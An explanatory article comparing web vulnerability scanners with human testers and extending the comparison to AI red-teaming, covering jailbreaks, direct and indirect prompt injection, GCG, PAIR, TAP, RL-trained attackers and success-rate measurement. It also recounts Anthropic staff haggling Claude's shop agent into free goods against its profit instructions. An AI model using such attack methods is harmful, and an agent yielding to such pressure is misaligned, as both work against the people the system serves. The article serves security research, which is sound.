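# What automated attack tools miss that human adversaries find: from web scanners to AI red-teaming

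## What is being compared?

Organisations use programs, people, or both to test whether a system can withstand attack. For a website, the program is typically a black-box scanner and the person is a penetration tester. For an AI system, this testing is called red-teaming, whether people or programs do it. For well over a decade, security researchers have studied what web scanners find and miss, and AI researchers now ask the same about automated attacks on language models.

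Two failures, one from each field, illustrate the comparison. For *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (2010), Doupé, Cova and Vigna built a website that sold photographs. They planted a flaw in its coupon system that let a customer apply one coupon to the same order repeatedly until the price reached zero. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. *Project Vend* recounts how staff used the office chat to talk Claude into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube, although it refused when they asked how to make harmful substances. The coupon requests were valid and the chat messages were ordinary English, but the results made no sense for a shop.

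### Scanners and penetration testers

A black-box scanner tests a web application from outside by sending attack inputs and reading the responses. Doupé and colleagues describe it as three modules. The crawler starts from a few URLs, follows links and redirects, and lists every place where the application accepts input, such as form fields, URL parameters and file uploads. For each input on that list and each type of flaw, the attacker module generates values likely to trigger the flaw, usually from rules of thumb or ready-made lists. The analysis module then examines the pages that come back. For example, if the response to a database attack contains a database error message, the module infers that a flaw exists.

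These modules correspond to the three things any tester, human or automated, must do to find a flaw: reach it, trigger it, and recognise that something went wrong.

Some flaws make the last of these easy. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker's JavaScript run in another visitor's browser as if the application had sent it, and a scanner can look for its own script in the page that comes back. SQL injection lets text typed into a form alter the commands the application sends to its database. Other flaws leave less of a trace. With broken access control, the application fails to define or enforce who may open what, so a visitor can open a stranger's profile by changing the user number in the web address. In a logic flaw, such as the coupon, each request is valid but the result breaks a rule the owners meant the application to enforce.

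Multi-step flaws are a separate difficulty because they appear only after several dependent actions in the right order. The photograph site had one in its comments, where a script ran only if the attacker logged in, wrote the comment containing it and then confirmed a preview.

A penetration tester is hired to attack a system, with permission, to find its flaws. In one definition in *penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, evaluators mimic real attacks, and most tests look for combinations of flaws that give more access than a single flaw would. According to the control text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8 Mappings*, penetration testing goes beyond automated scanning and calls for people with demonstrable skill.

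Testers can also ask what the rules are. OWASP's *Testing for business logic*, part of an older guide from a web security foundation, advises them to have the client walk them through the application, to find out what limits the business puts on its users, and then to check whether the software enforces those limits. One test on its list is whether somebody can use a function more often than the business allows, which is the coupon exactly. (Testers use software as well. OWASP recommends proxies that display every request so that the tester can alter it. But the tester decides what to alter and why.)

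### Attacks on AI systems

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps through tools such as email, a browser or a shell, whereas a chatbot just answers questions. The shopkeeper in Anthropic's office was an agent that could search the web, write emails, keep notes, chat with customers and change the prices at the checkout. An agent that goes wrong may therefore lose money or files.

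The names for attacks on these systems depend on who attacks and against whose wishes. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as help with a weapon. A prompt injection gives the model instructions that conflict with those of someone it should obey first. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automated attacker at OpenAI, distinguishes two forms. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the attack, hoping to override the instructions of the company that set the system up. In an indirect prompt injection, the attack is in material the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page, and makes the agent act against its user's wishes. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), jailbreaks usually concern content that could harm the public, while prompt injections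 harm specific users by making the agent leak their data or delete their files.

The free tungsten cube doesn't fit neatly under any of these labels. A discount code is not forbidden content, and the staff haggled rather than planting instructions in a document. The discounts were a mistake because the shopkeeper's instructions were to make a profit; they might have been fine in a shop clearing out old stock. This is a context-dependent failure, meaning behaviour that is wrong only because of who is asking, what happened before, or the rules of the deployment (the particular setting in which the model is used).

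Red-teaming means attacking an AI system, with permission, to find its failures, and it covers all of the above. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 US executive order that defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order counts discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour among the flaws. This definition is much broader than penetration testing, where the tester tries to get past security features.

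### What "automated" can mean

Ahmad and colleagues call testing automated when AI models or templates generate the attacks. At least four rather different things answer to that description.

The simplest is a fixed attack set, a list of attack prompts that somebody wrote beforehand and a program replays unchanged, much like the ready-made lists in a web scanner. Only the replaying is automatic. *Learning to Inject* (2026) takes six such strategies, all written by people, from AgentDojo, a benchmark that places attacks in the simulated emails and other material that an agent handles. Nasr and colleagues object to testing defences with fixed attack sets because the prompts worked against earlier models when they were published, and because a developer can usually defeat any one fixed strategy easily.

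Generic optimisation replaces the list with an algorithm that changes the attack text in small steps to raise a score. The standard example is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which appends a string of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and swaps them one after another. It uses the target model's gradients to guide the swaps, so it needs access to the model's internals. It also needs many queries. Nasr and colleagues put it at 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens. GCG responds to the target only through a numerical score, and researchers often run it unmodified, whatever defence the model has.

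In adaptive search by a prompted model, an attacker model (a language model that writes and revises attacks on another model) gets a goal, proposes an attack, receives the target's reply and tries again. An attack is adaptive if the attacker revises it in response to what the target does. Nasr and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires the attacker to change its strategy to counter the design of the defence. Two such methods, PAIR and TAP, recur in the literature; *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes PAIR as a conversation over many rounds and TAP as a tree search. In a more elaborate setup by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker model saves a draft to a file, submits it to the target, gets back scores and a record of what the target did, and edits the file. Prompting does not change the attacker model's weights, so whatever it learns about one target is lost at the end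 of the run unless somebody saves it in notes.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights. The developer rewards the model for attacks that succeed, which makes similar attacks more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-Red this way, together with a varied group of defender models. The attacker earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned theirs for resisting the attack and still finishing their user's task. The main obstacle is sparse reward. *Climbing the Hill* points out that an attacker that never succeeds against a strong target receives no reward, so it has nothing to learn from.

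"Trained" also covers a very wide range. The attacker in *Learning to Inject* is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that can use up to 260 evaluations for each pairing of a user task and an attack goal. GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and its training used compute on the scale of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

The borders between these categories are not settled. *Climbing the Hill* classifies TAP as search, *Learning to Inject* classifies it as optimisation, and Nasr and colleagues mention it alongside GCG as a generic method that people run on small budgets. A bare statement that "automated attacks failed" against a model is therefore almost uninformative, since it might mean that a program replayed last year's prompts.

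### Which humans?

"Human red-teamers" is almost as loose a term. It includes hired experts, who work to a brief. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI looks for outsiders who have experience of adversarial testing or know a subject such as law, medicine or the politics of a region. It may give them a model before release, sometimes before adding any safeguards. Their instructions range from open-ended exploration to a list of threats to check.

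In a prize contest, the organisers publish targets and goals, and anyone may try. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants. They note that people differ in skill at this, so a crowd's success is weak evidence of how well one of its members would have done alone.

Ordinary users have no assigned task and often don't intend to test anything. Anthropic's staff were the ordinary users of its office shop. *Project Vend* (2025), on the second phase of the experiment, reports that Anthropic later gave *Wall Street Journal* reporters access to the AI shopkeeper, after staff had begun to lose interest. Neither group is a fair sample of the public (Anthropic admits that its employees are not entirely typical customers), but both chose their own aims. Contest entrants with assigned goals can find new ways to reach those goals, but they have no reason to look for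 failures that the organisers never thought of.

A comparison of people with programs has to specify who or what the attackers were, what information they had, and how they had prepared. While preparing an attack, GPT-Red often received the target's token log-likelihoods, which measure how probable the target model rated each piece of text, and someone typing into a shop's chat window doesn't get those. *AutoPI* (2026) compares its own untrained attacker with others and cautions that every figure should be read with the knowledge that two of the others had been trained beforehand, one of them with resources its developers did not report. It also notes that an attempt takes different amounts of resources for different attackers. Human attempts vary too, since an expert may spend an afternoon on one and a bored colleague ten seconds, but each counts as one attempt in the table.

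### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, but authors differ on what counts as an attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published rates are shares of goals, because the researchers try many times for each harmful request and record a success if any try works. Where the unit is a test scenario, a better name is scenario coverage, the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

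The two can lie very far apart. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, and tries are independent, then the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had 392 tries at each request and the other had one. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Likewise, if 500 contestants each make one attempt on a scenario, each with a 1% chance of success, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one will break it. Real attempts are not independent, since people borrow one another's ideas and models repeat themselves, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, comparing a crowd's coverage with a program's success on its first try is not useful.

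A figure's label does not always show whether it measures scenario coverage or an average across attempts. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues define "attack success rate" as the percentage of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds, which is scenario coverage. Elsewhere in the same work, they report an average across attempts.

A judge, which may be a program, a model or a person, must also decide whether an attack succeeded. AgentDojo uses a program that checks whether the agent carried out the injected task. *PISmith* (2026) uses a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to answer yes or no. Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that their successful attacks had not merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

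Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes do not cancel out. If the true success rate is α, the judge will on average report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two systems that both give way to half of all attacks, and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues the measured rates come out at 46 per cent for one system and 60 per cent for the other, purely because the judge errs in different directions on their outputs. The same can happen between two attackers if one of them tends to produce garbled replies that the judge mistakes for compliance.

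All of these judges need a description of what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's program can check for an injected task because the benchmark specifies that task. A judge would need the rule that a coupon counts once per order to catch the coupon case. To catch the tungsten cube case, it would need some information about which discounts the shop's owner would have agreed to.

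## What did studies of web scanners find?

Counting the flaws a scanner misses requires a complete list of the flaws in a website, and most websites have no such list. Doupé and colleagues therefore built their own site, a photo shop called WackoPicko, and planted sixteen flaws of kinds common in real applications. They didn't use existing practice sites because some are teaching aids rather than realistic websites, and others are so well known that vendors may have tuned their scanners to them.

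WackoPicko otherwise worked like a normal shop, where users could register, upload photos, comment on them and buy high-quality copies through a cart that accepted coupons. Any visitor could exploit ten of the flaws, while the other six required a login.

### Eleven scanners in a photo shop

Doupé and colleagues tested eleven scanners, eight proprietary and three open source, at prices from nothing to $32,500. They reset the site to the same state before every run and tested each scanner with three levels of help. At the first level, the scanner received only the address of the home page, and at the second it also received a working login. At the third, a person browsed the site through the scanner, visited every vulnerable page, uploaded a picture, bought a photo and applied a coupon, so the scanner had a record of these steps before it started.

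Together, the eleven scanners found eight of the sixteen flaws. Several of the eight allowed reflected attacks, in which the application returns the hostile input in its response to the same request. In a stored attack, the application saves the input, and the damage happens later, when someone opens a page that uses it. The table shows how many scanners found each of the eight flaws.

| Flaw | Found with no help | Found at any level of help |
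|---|---|---|
| Reflected cross-site scripting, in the search box | 10 | 11 |
| Reflected SQL injection, in the login form | 6 | 11 |
| Stored cross-site scripting, in the guestbook | 5 | 10 |
| Cross-site scripting behind a Flash form | 0 | 6 |
| File exposure (reading the server's private files) | 4 | 4 |
| File inclusion (making the server run an outside script) | 4 | 4 |
| Cross-site scripting behind a JavaScript form | 3 | 3 |
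| Command injection (making the server run system commands) | 1 | 1 |

(For file inclusion, the text of the paper credits three scanners and its results table four.)

No scanner found any of the other eight, at any level of help:

- the reusable coupon;
- the script in a photo comment, behind the preview step;
- forceful browsing, in which anyone who had the address of a high-quality photo could open it without an account, let alone a purchase;
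- parameter manipulation (changing the user number in a profile's address);
- a stored SQL injection in the first name that users gave at registration, which took effect on a later page listing people with similar names;
- directory traversal, in which the tag on an uploaded picture could send the file to a folder where it didn't belong;
- an administrator account whose password was the same as its username;
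- administrator session numbers that went up by one each time, so that an attacker could guess the next one.

Doupé and colleagues call only the coupon problem a logic flaw. The SQL injection and the directory traversal are ordinary technical flaws in places that take several steps to reach, and the weak password does not involve a subtle business rule. The session numbers were also nearly off limits, because the researchers gave the scanners no administrator login. They reasoned that nobody would run a scanner on the part of a live site where it could delete accounts. A scanner could still have got in by guessing the weak password, and one did guess it but never reported doing so.

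The best four scanners found six flaws each, and the average was between four and five. Help from a person raised the total number of detections across all eleven scanners from 33 to 50, but the whole gain came from four of the flaws in the table. Even after someone had guided the scanners through the purchase and applied the coupon, none reported that a coupon could be used twice.

A scanner's price was a poor predictor of how many flaws it found. Burp, which cost about $190, found six, and the scanner that cost up to $32,500 found five. Scan times ranged from 74 seconds for Burp to six hours for N-Stalker, although most scanners finished within half an hour.

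Doupé and colleagues also had a group of students with average security skills analyse the site. The students found fifteen of the sixteen flaws, missing only forceful browsing.

This striking result comes from a very small comparison. The paper describes the students in two sentences and does not give their number, the hours they worked or whether they could read the source code. The result would be much stronger evidence for human testing if four students had worked for an afternoon than if thirty had worked for a month. The students also worked as a group, so it is fairer to compare the fifteen flaws they found with the eight that all the scanners found between them than with the six found by the best single scanner. Still, the gap is hard to explain by effort alone, because eleven scanners were run three times each and all missed the same eight flaws.

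The scanners also raised false alarms, which somebody has to check by hand. Milescan raised none at any level of help, but it found only three flaws. Webinspect raised 215, 317 and 297 at the three levels and found at most six real flaws. No other scanner raised more than 26. Most of the false alarms were reports that the site revealed where files were stored on the server. In some cases, a scanner had entered file names into the guestbook as part of an attack and later reported its own entries as a leak.

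### Reflected and stored attacks

Bau, Bursztein and colleagues (2010), in *State of the art automated black-box web application vulnerability testing*, tested eight leading scanners on older versions of widely used web applications, whose flaws were already public, and on a website they built themselves. According to *State of The Art*, their slides for the study, the older applications were Drupal, phpBB2 and WordPress, and the purpose-built site had about 90 confirmed flaws. That is a much larger sample than WackoPicko's sixteen.

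The scanners did fairly well at finding textbook cross-site scripting and SQL injection, information leaks and badly configured servers. Many missed stored cross-site scripting and stored SQL injection. In these cases on the test site, input went into the database and came out on a later page, which in some instances only a different user could see. A scanner that checks for its script only in the next response will miss it. A chief technology officer acknowledged this weakness to the researchers.

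WackoPicko's results fit this pattern only in part. Ten of the eleven scanners found the stored script in the guestbook, with or without help, but none found the stored SQL injection. The guestbook showed each entry to everyone as soon as a visitor posted it. To find the SQL injection, a scanner had to register an account, put the attack in the name field and then open a different page. The number of steps between an attack and its effect therefore seems to matter more than whether the attack is stored.

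Some of the misses that Bau and colleagues recorded had more to do with what vendors chose to test than with the limits of automation. The scanners were poor at detecting cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send an unintended request. According to an anecdote in the slides, this check was left out on purpose. No scanner detected the malware on the test site, which included a script on the login page that recorded keystrokes. The researchers wondered whether this was because the payment-card industry's security standard did not require it. Vendors can fix such omissions by writing more tests, so the omissions are weak evidence about what automated testing can do in principle.

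No scanner came in the top three for every class of flaw, so a buyer could not simply pick the best one. Some scanners found a lot and raised few false alarms, while others found little and raised many, so finding more flaws did not require raising more false alarms. To check for false alarms, Bau and colleagues had planted harmless items that a scanner might mistake for flaws, such as a comment inside a script. Two scanners reported the comment as a flaw, one of them thirteen times.

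The flaw classes in the slides are all technical and none covers business rules, so this larger study provides no second data point on the coupon problem.

### People and tools on the same applications

Experimenters already know how to describe the flaws they plant. Several other studies compared what people and tools found in applications that programmers had written for other purposes.

In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner (2011) studied nine versions of a small community website where members take a personality test and look for others to contact. Nine professional teams had each written one version in 30 hours for a programming contest. Finifter read the source code of all nine and confirmed each suspected flaw by building an attack that exploited it. For the automated testing, the researchers again used Burp, in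 a newer version. They crawled each site by hand before Burp scanned it and checked its findings afterwards.

The two methods found 91 flaws in total. The reviewer found 71 and Burp found 39, with only 19 in common. The reviewer spent between 99 and 256 minutes reading each application's code, or about 26 hours altogether, and found nearly three flaws an hour.

Even that overlap of 19 is misleadingly high, because 18 of the shared flaws came from a single application, whose programmers had put in no protection against cross-site scripting. In the other eight applications, the reviewer and the scanner found 58 flaws between them, with only one in common.

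The human reviewer was better at finding stored cross-site scripting and ways around login or permission checks. The scanner found more of the reflected cross-site scripting and SQL injection flaws, although there were only four SQL injection flaws across all nine applications. In one of the Java applications, the scanner found seven flaws that the reviewer missed and overlooked one that the reviewer found.

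The 20 flaws that only Burp found help show why people miss flaws. In eight cases the reviewer had found a similar flaw elsewhere in the same application, so he evidently knew what to look for and overlooked it. Another eight were in the code of frameworks the teams had used, which he had not read. For the remaining four he had found nothing similar in that application, and he may have lacked the knowledge to spot them. Haste may also have contributed, although Finifter and Wagner found no link between his speed and the number of flaws he found. In seven of the nine reviews he read more than 500 lines an hour, the top of the range they quote for a normal inspection, but some of those lines were page layout or generated code, which need little attention.

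This study compares a reviewer who has the source code with a scanner that doesn't. Sixteen of the 52 flaws that only the reviewer found were application-wide weaknesses in classes where Burp found nothing, and seven of those sixteen concerned how the application stored its passwords. Password storage is visible in the code but barely shows in the pages the website returns, so a penetration tester working from outside would have had the same trouble as the scanner. The study is therefore good evidence that code review and scanning find different flaws, but weaker evidence that people are better than programs at finding them.

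Medical records systems are larger and closer to everyday use. *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Austin, 2011) compared four techniques for finding vulnerabilities in two of them, OpenEMR and Tolven eCHR. Exploratory manual testing relies on the tester's instinct and experience, while systematic manual testing follows a plan written beforehand. Automated penetration testing uses a black-box scanner, and static analysis uses a program to search the source code for suspicious patterns without running it. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin and colleagues, 2013) added a third system, PatientOS, and found similar results.

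Almost no individual flaw turned up under more than one technique. Systematic manual testing found the most design flaws, which are problems in the architecture, such as a missing login check. Static analysis found the most implementation bugs, which are mistakes in particular pieces of code. Automated penetration testing found the most flaws per hour, but this rate somewhat overstates the tools' efficiency because the 2013 study counted only the hours spent reviewing possible flaws, not setup time.

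How testers planned their work mattered as much as who did it. They found more by testing systematically than by exploring on hunches. But a plan can also be poor. Austin examined the step-by-step scripts that a US certification body used to test medical records systems by hand. The scripts dealt mainly with features such as passwords and encryption, and would never have caught the common coding flaws that Austin used to break into two systems. For this comparison, a person following such a script is much like a fixed attack set.

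In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system used by clinics and hospitals in several countries. It had nearly four million lines of code, about eight times as many as the largest system in the earlier work. The testers were five researchers and 63 students on a graduate security course, most of whom had little security experience. For the exploratory part, each student attacked the system alone for three hours, recording the session on video and describing aloud any flaws they found, for a total of 189 hours. For the systematic part, students and researchers wrote test cases from an OWASP checklist. One test case was an attempt to create an account with a very common password, which the system should have refused.

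Static analysis again found the most flaws, but exploratory testing found more severe ones, and every technique found some that the others missed. Unlike in Austin's study, the two manual techniques found about as many flaws per hour as the automated ones, or more. Between the two studies, Metro (2020), in *An Empirical Case Study to Compare the Effectiveness and Efficiency*, a master's thesis from the same university, had also found automated penetration testing to be fastest. The size of the system, the choice of tools and the skill of the testers could each explain the different results. These studies did not vary them one at a time, so neither result is a sound basis for planning a budget.

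Elder and colleagues also report that one of their two scanners had rules for 33 types of weakness and the other for 44, with only nine in common. Together the rules covered seven of the ten categories in the OWASP Top Ten, a regularly updated list of the most serious web security risks, so the scanners could not look for weaknesses in the other three. The scanners also needed human input to start. In the students' exercise, they used recordings of five of the students' manual test cases, which supplied the pages to attack and the order in which to visit them.

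### Planted flaws, unknown totals and uneven testers

Scanners missed half of the flaws in WackoPicko, but that share depends on which flaws Doupé and colleagues chose to plant, so it doesn't show that scanners miss half of all flaws. If the application had contained ten search boxes open to cross-site scripting and one flawed coupon, the same scanners would have looked excellent. Real applications don't have planted flaws, but nobody knows how many flaws they contain. Finifter and Wagner's 91 flaws are everything that one reader and one scanner found, and a second reader might have found more. For large systems, Elder and colleagues conclude that when a tool reports something that is not on the list of known flaws, the list may be wrong.

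None of these studies compared a scanner with experienced professional penetration testers. The human testers were students, the researchers themselves, or, in Finifter's case, a single reviewer with some earlier practice. Professionals would probably have found more, so the studies may understate what people can do. They may also understate what current tools can do. Doupé and colleagues tested versions from around 2009, and one obstacle they set was a form written in Flash, which browsers no longer run. Elder and colleagues began collecting data in 2020.

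The best-supported conclusion from the comparisons is that people and tools find different flaws. This held on small contest websites and on large medical systems, and with different tools and testers. The evidence on logic flaws is much thinner than their reputation suggests. WackoPicko had only one, the coupon flaw. Eleven scanners missed it, but how far that result applies to other logic flaws depends on why they missed it. Finifter and Wagner's nearest category was ways round login and permission checks, where the reviewer clearly did better, but there were at most eight cases. Austin's design flaws are a broader class, in which a missing login check counts the same as a broken business rule.

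## Why did scanners miss logic and multi-step flaws?

Doupé and colleagues counted how many requests each scanner sent to each vulnerable page of WackoPicko, and how many accounts, comments and uploads it created. For several flaws that every scanner missed, these counts show whether the scanners failed to reach the flaw, trigger it or recognise it.

### Where the scanners stopped

Testing the upload flaw requires uploading a picture, and no scanner did this unaided, even with a working login. A person then tried to demonstrate an upload through each scanner. Afterwards, AppScan uploaded 324 pictures and Webinspect 166. The demonstration failed with three of the other scanners because Hailstorm's built-in browser could not send the file and N-Stalker and NTOSpider did not forward it properly. These three failures were software bugs, so they provide little evidence about the limits of automation.

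Doupé and colleagues say the scanners missed the flaw because uploads failed. That can't be the whole explanation, because AppScan and Webinspect uploaded 490 pictures between them and still did not report the flaw.

After a demonstration, all eleven scanners could post a photo comment, but most failed to trigger the flaw there. The site displayed scripts safely on the preview page but not in the published comment. Some scanners save time by first sending a few special characters and trying real attacks only if the characters come back unchanged. The preview page returned them in a harmless form, so most scanners apparently stopped there. Doupé and colleagues call this a plausible explanation, and the comments left on the site fit it. Only four scanners posted any text of their own, and only Webinspect posted a script that worked. The shortcut makes sense for a search box, where the next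 page shows the whole effect of a request, but here the effect appeared only on the page after the preview.

Webinspect then failed to detect that its script had worked. The script was in a comment under a photo on the site, but Webinspect's report did not mention it. Similarly, NTOSpider guessed the administrator's password but did not report it, even though the site responded differently than it had to all the scanner's other login attempts. A person would probably have noticed that the login had opened the administrator's control panel.

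For some flaws, different scanners failed at different steps. Eight of the eleven scanners never tried changing the user number in a profile's address. Two tried other numbers but found none that worked. Only NTOSpider found one that did, but it didn't report the flaw, because a profile page looks the same whether or not the visitor is entitled to see it. To recognise the flaw, a scanner needed to know which pages were supposed to require a login, and none of the eleven worked this out.

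Scanners can recognize a flaw much more easily when its symptom would be wrong in any application. The page with WackoPicko's command injection flaw never showed the output of the commands. Burp, the only scanner to find the flaw, sent a slow command and detected that the page came back late. No website should pause because a visitor typed a system command into a password box, so Burp could detect the flaw without any information about how a photo shop should work.

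### The coupon, step by step

The scanners had trouble reaching the coupon form without help because it appeared only after a user had logged in and put a picture in the cart. Of the eleven scanners, one requested the coupon page unaided, three did when given a login, and all did after a person had shown them a purchase. AppScan then sent the page 329 requests, and Burp sent 314.

To trigger the flaw, a scanner had to submit a valid coupon code twice for the same order. Attack modules usually replace one field at a time with a hostile value, and a hostile value in the coupon field is just an invalid coupon. But each scanner had a recording of a valid coupon request, and sending it again might have been enough. The request counts don't show whether any scanner did this, so one may have triggered the flaw by accident.

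Even a scanner that applied the same discount code twice would have received an ordinary cart page with a lower total, on time and with no error message or script. *Toward Black-Box Detection of Logic Flaws in Web Applications* (Pellegrino and Balzarotti, 2014) compares this with adding a product to the cart. Adding the same product twice is a normal feature of a shop, while adding the same discount code twice is probably a flaw. A person can easily tell the two apart, but to a scanner both are repeated requests that succeed. To distinguish them, it would need the rule that an order may use a code only once. The shop's owner sets that rule, and another shop could reasonably let customers use the same code several times.

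Nobody can write a single description that covers all logic flaws, because each depends on what a particular application is for. Cross-site scripting is easier to scan for. Felmetsger, Cavedon and colleagues (2010) point out in *Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* that one description covers it everywhere, namely that outside input reaches a sensitive operation without a proper check. A vendor can build that description into a scanner once and use it on every website.

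The three conditions combine as a product:

P(find) = P(reach) × P(trigger | reach) × P(recognise | trigger)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the chance of triggering the flaw once the tester has reached it, and the third is the chance of recognising it once the tester has triggered it. No one has measured these terms for the coupon, but invented numbers show how the formula behaves. Suppose that a scanner reaches the coupon form half the time, triggers the flaw in 40 per cent of those cases, and recognises it in 5 per cent of the cases where it triggers it. Then

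0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01

or one chance in a hundred. Doubling the trigger term to 0.8 raises the result to 0.02. If instead somebody writes the rule down for the scanner, and recognition rises to 0.9, the result is 0.18. Perfect reach and perfect triggering together would give only 0.05 without the rule.

Running the scanner more often may not help much either. Repeated runs improve the odds when the scanner misses a flaw by chance, but a scanner without the rule will probably fail to recognise the flaw on every run.

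For other flaws, the weakest term is reach. In *Expanding Human Interactions for In-Depth Testing of Web Applications*, McAllister, Kirda and Kruegel (2008) found that scanners commonly missed flaws because they could not produce enough valid requests to get to them. The scanners were usually adequate at attacking inputs and reading responses. But McAllister and colleagues tested only for cross-site scripting, where recognition is comparatively easy. Doupé and colleagues' difficulty scores, which they describe as subjective, fit both accounts. The script in the photo comment gets 2 points for detection and 8 for reach without human guidance. The coupon gets 9 for each, and human guidance lowers its reach score to 6 but leaves its detection score at 9.

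### Getting further into the application

McAllister and colleagues say scanners fail to reach parts of a site because they don't work toward a goal. A human tester on a shopping site knows that people come to buy things and roughly what steps that takes, while a scanner collects input fields and attacks them. On a simple blog, none of the three existing tools the researchers tried could fill in two fields and press two buttons in the right order to post a comment.

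To give their scanner a goal, the researchers recorded a person completing a task, such as a purchase. The scanner then replayed the recording one step at a time, attacking the inputs at each step before moving on. In an online shop, this led the scanner to a contact form with eight stored cross-site scripting flaws, which two existing scanners had missed.

The researchers then let the scanner also attack everything else it could reach from each step, and it found none of the eight. They had warned that such attacks could spoil the rest of the recording, for instance by following the link that removes items from the cart. When they restored the application's data after each round of attacks, the scanner found all eight again. This method helps the scanner reach more of the application, but somebody must first record the right task. Restoring the data also requires access to the application's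 internals.

*Enemy of the State* (Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues, 2012) describes a scanner designed to work without the recording. It tracks the application's state, meaning any stored information that affects what the application does next, such as whether the visitor is logged in or has something in the cart. A black-box scanner can't read the state directly, but it can send the same request twice. If the second response differs from the first, something in between must have changed the state. The scanner compares only the links and forms on the two pages, since these determine what a visitor can do next.

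It must then work out which of the intervening requests made the difference. It gives each one a score and picks the highest:

1 − (1 − (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 1))² + *b*/(*d* + 1)

Here *n* is how often the scanner has made the request, *c* is how often it has credited the request with a change of state, and *d* is how many requests have followed it. The bonus *b* is 0.2 for a request that submits data and 0.1 for one that fetches a page. Before the bonus, a request that has never been credited with a change scores 0.75 after being made once and 0.19 after being made nine times. A wrong guess therefore tends to correct itself as the scanner repeats the request and nothing changes.

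The scanner uses these guesses to build a map of the states and the requests that lead from one to another. It explores each state as fully as it can before sending a request that might change it. If an attack changes the state, the scanner returns to the earlier state or resets the application.

The state-aware scanner ran more code than its rivals in all eight applications tested. It used the attacks from w3af, an open-source scanner, so comparing the two isolates the effect of better crawling. With code coverage measured as the percentage improvement over a simple program that downloads pages, the state-aware scanner beat w3af by between about half a percentage point and 141 points.

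The gain in flaws found was much smaller. The state-aware scanner found nine real flaws to w3af's six, and none in five of the eight applications. No other scanner found three of the nine. One of those three was a script in the comments of a conference website, which w3af missed because it had logged itself out before testing the page. Another scanner, Skipfish, skipped the page because its content seemed to vary at random, but Skipfish's own requests were changing it.

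The method also assumes that nobody else is using the site, because another visitor's comment would look like a change of state. The researchers had to remove a "recently online" list from two forums for this reason. The scanner must also be able to reset the application, and it would have missed the coupon flaw because its borrowed attacks cover only familiar technical flaws.

### Following an input to another page

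The script in the photo comment went undetected until *Black Widow* (Eriksson, Pellegrino and Sabelfeld, 2021) introduced a scanner that follows data from one page to another. The scanner enters a different string of eight random letters in each input field and records where it put each one. If a string later appears on another page, the two pages are connected, so the scanner attacks the field and checks the page where the string appeared. It also records the route to each page so that it can repeat a sequence such as writing a comment, previewing it and confirming it.

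To recognise a successful attack, Black Widow adds a small function to every page. Each attack script tries to call this function with a random number. If the function receives the number, the script has run, and the scanner can tell which attack was responsible. Black Widow raised no false alarms on the ten applications in the study.

Eriksson and colleagues used the server's record of executed code to see how far each scanner got in posting a comment on a photo in WackoPicko. More than a decade after the original study, the scanners still failed, though at different points.

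| Scanner | How far it got | Likely reason it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| jÄk, ZAP | Did not open the photos | Could not handle a login form written in faulty HTML |
| w3af | Opened a photo | Did not recognise the comment box as an input |
| Skipfish | Opened a photo | Probably logged itself out |
| Enemy of the State | Posted an empty comment | Attacked each form separately |
| Arachni | Posted a comment containing a script | Did not connect the published comment with its own attack |
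| Black Widow | Posted a script and reported the flaw | |

The state-aware scanner of 2012 could publish a comment, so it had largely solved the problem of reaching the flaw, but it failed to put a working attack in the comment. Like Webinspect in 2010, Arachni planted a script but did not report it. Black Widow fixed all three steps for this flaw, particularly the link between triggering it on one page and recognising it on another.

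Black Widow found 25 cross-site scripting flaws across the ten applications, six of them previously unknown and in software that people were actively using. Following data between pages helped it find 13 of the 25. It still had trouble staying logged in. On the publishing system Drupal, it followed the logout link early and could not log back in, and the 2012 scanner covered more of the code.

Black Widow tests only for cross-site scripting. Its method relies on the input coming back as text and on the rule that a stranger's script should not run. Even that rule has exceptions, since WordPress did not count the two findings in its software as vulnerabilities because they were so hard to exploit. Neither feature helps a scanner test a coupon. The coupon code may well reappear on the cart page, but it is supposed to, and no script runs.

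Scanners also still fell short of getting deep into applications. *Black Ostrich* (2023) names as a major reason the checks that forms use to require an email address, phone number or postcode in a certain format. The paper extends Black Widow to work out what input such forms will accept.

### Finding or writing the rules

Felmetsger and colleagues' tool, Waler, tries to recognize logic flaws by inferring an application's rules from normal use, since applications rarely come with a written specification. Scripts operate the application as a customer or administrator would, while another program records the values of its variables. Anything that holds throughout the recordings becomes a candidate rule, for example that shipping is free only when the cart holds more than five items.

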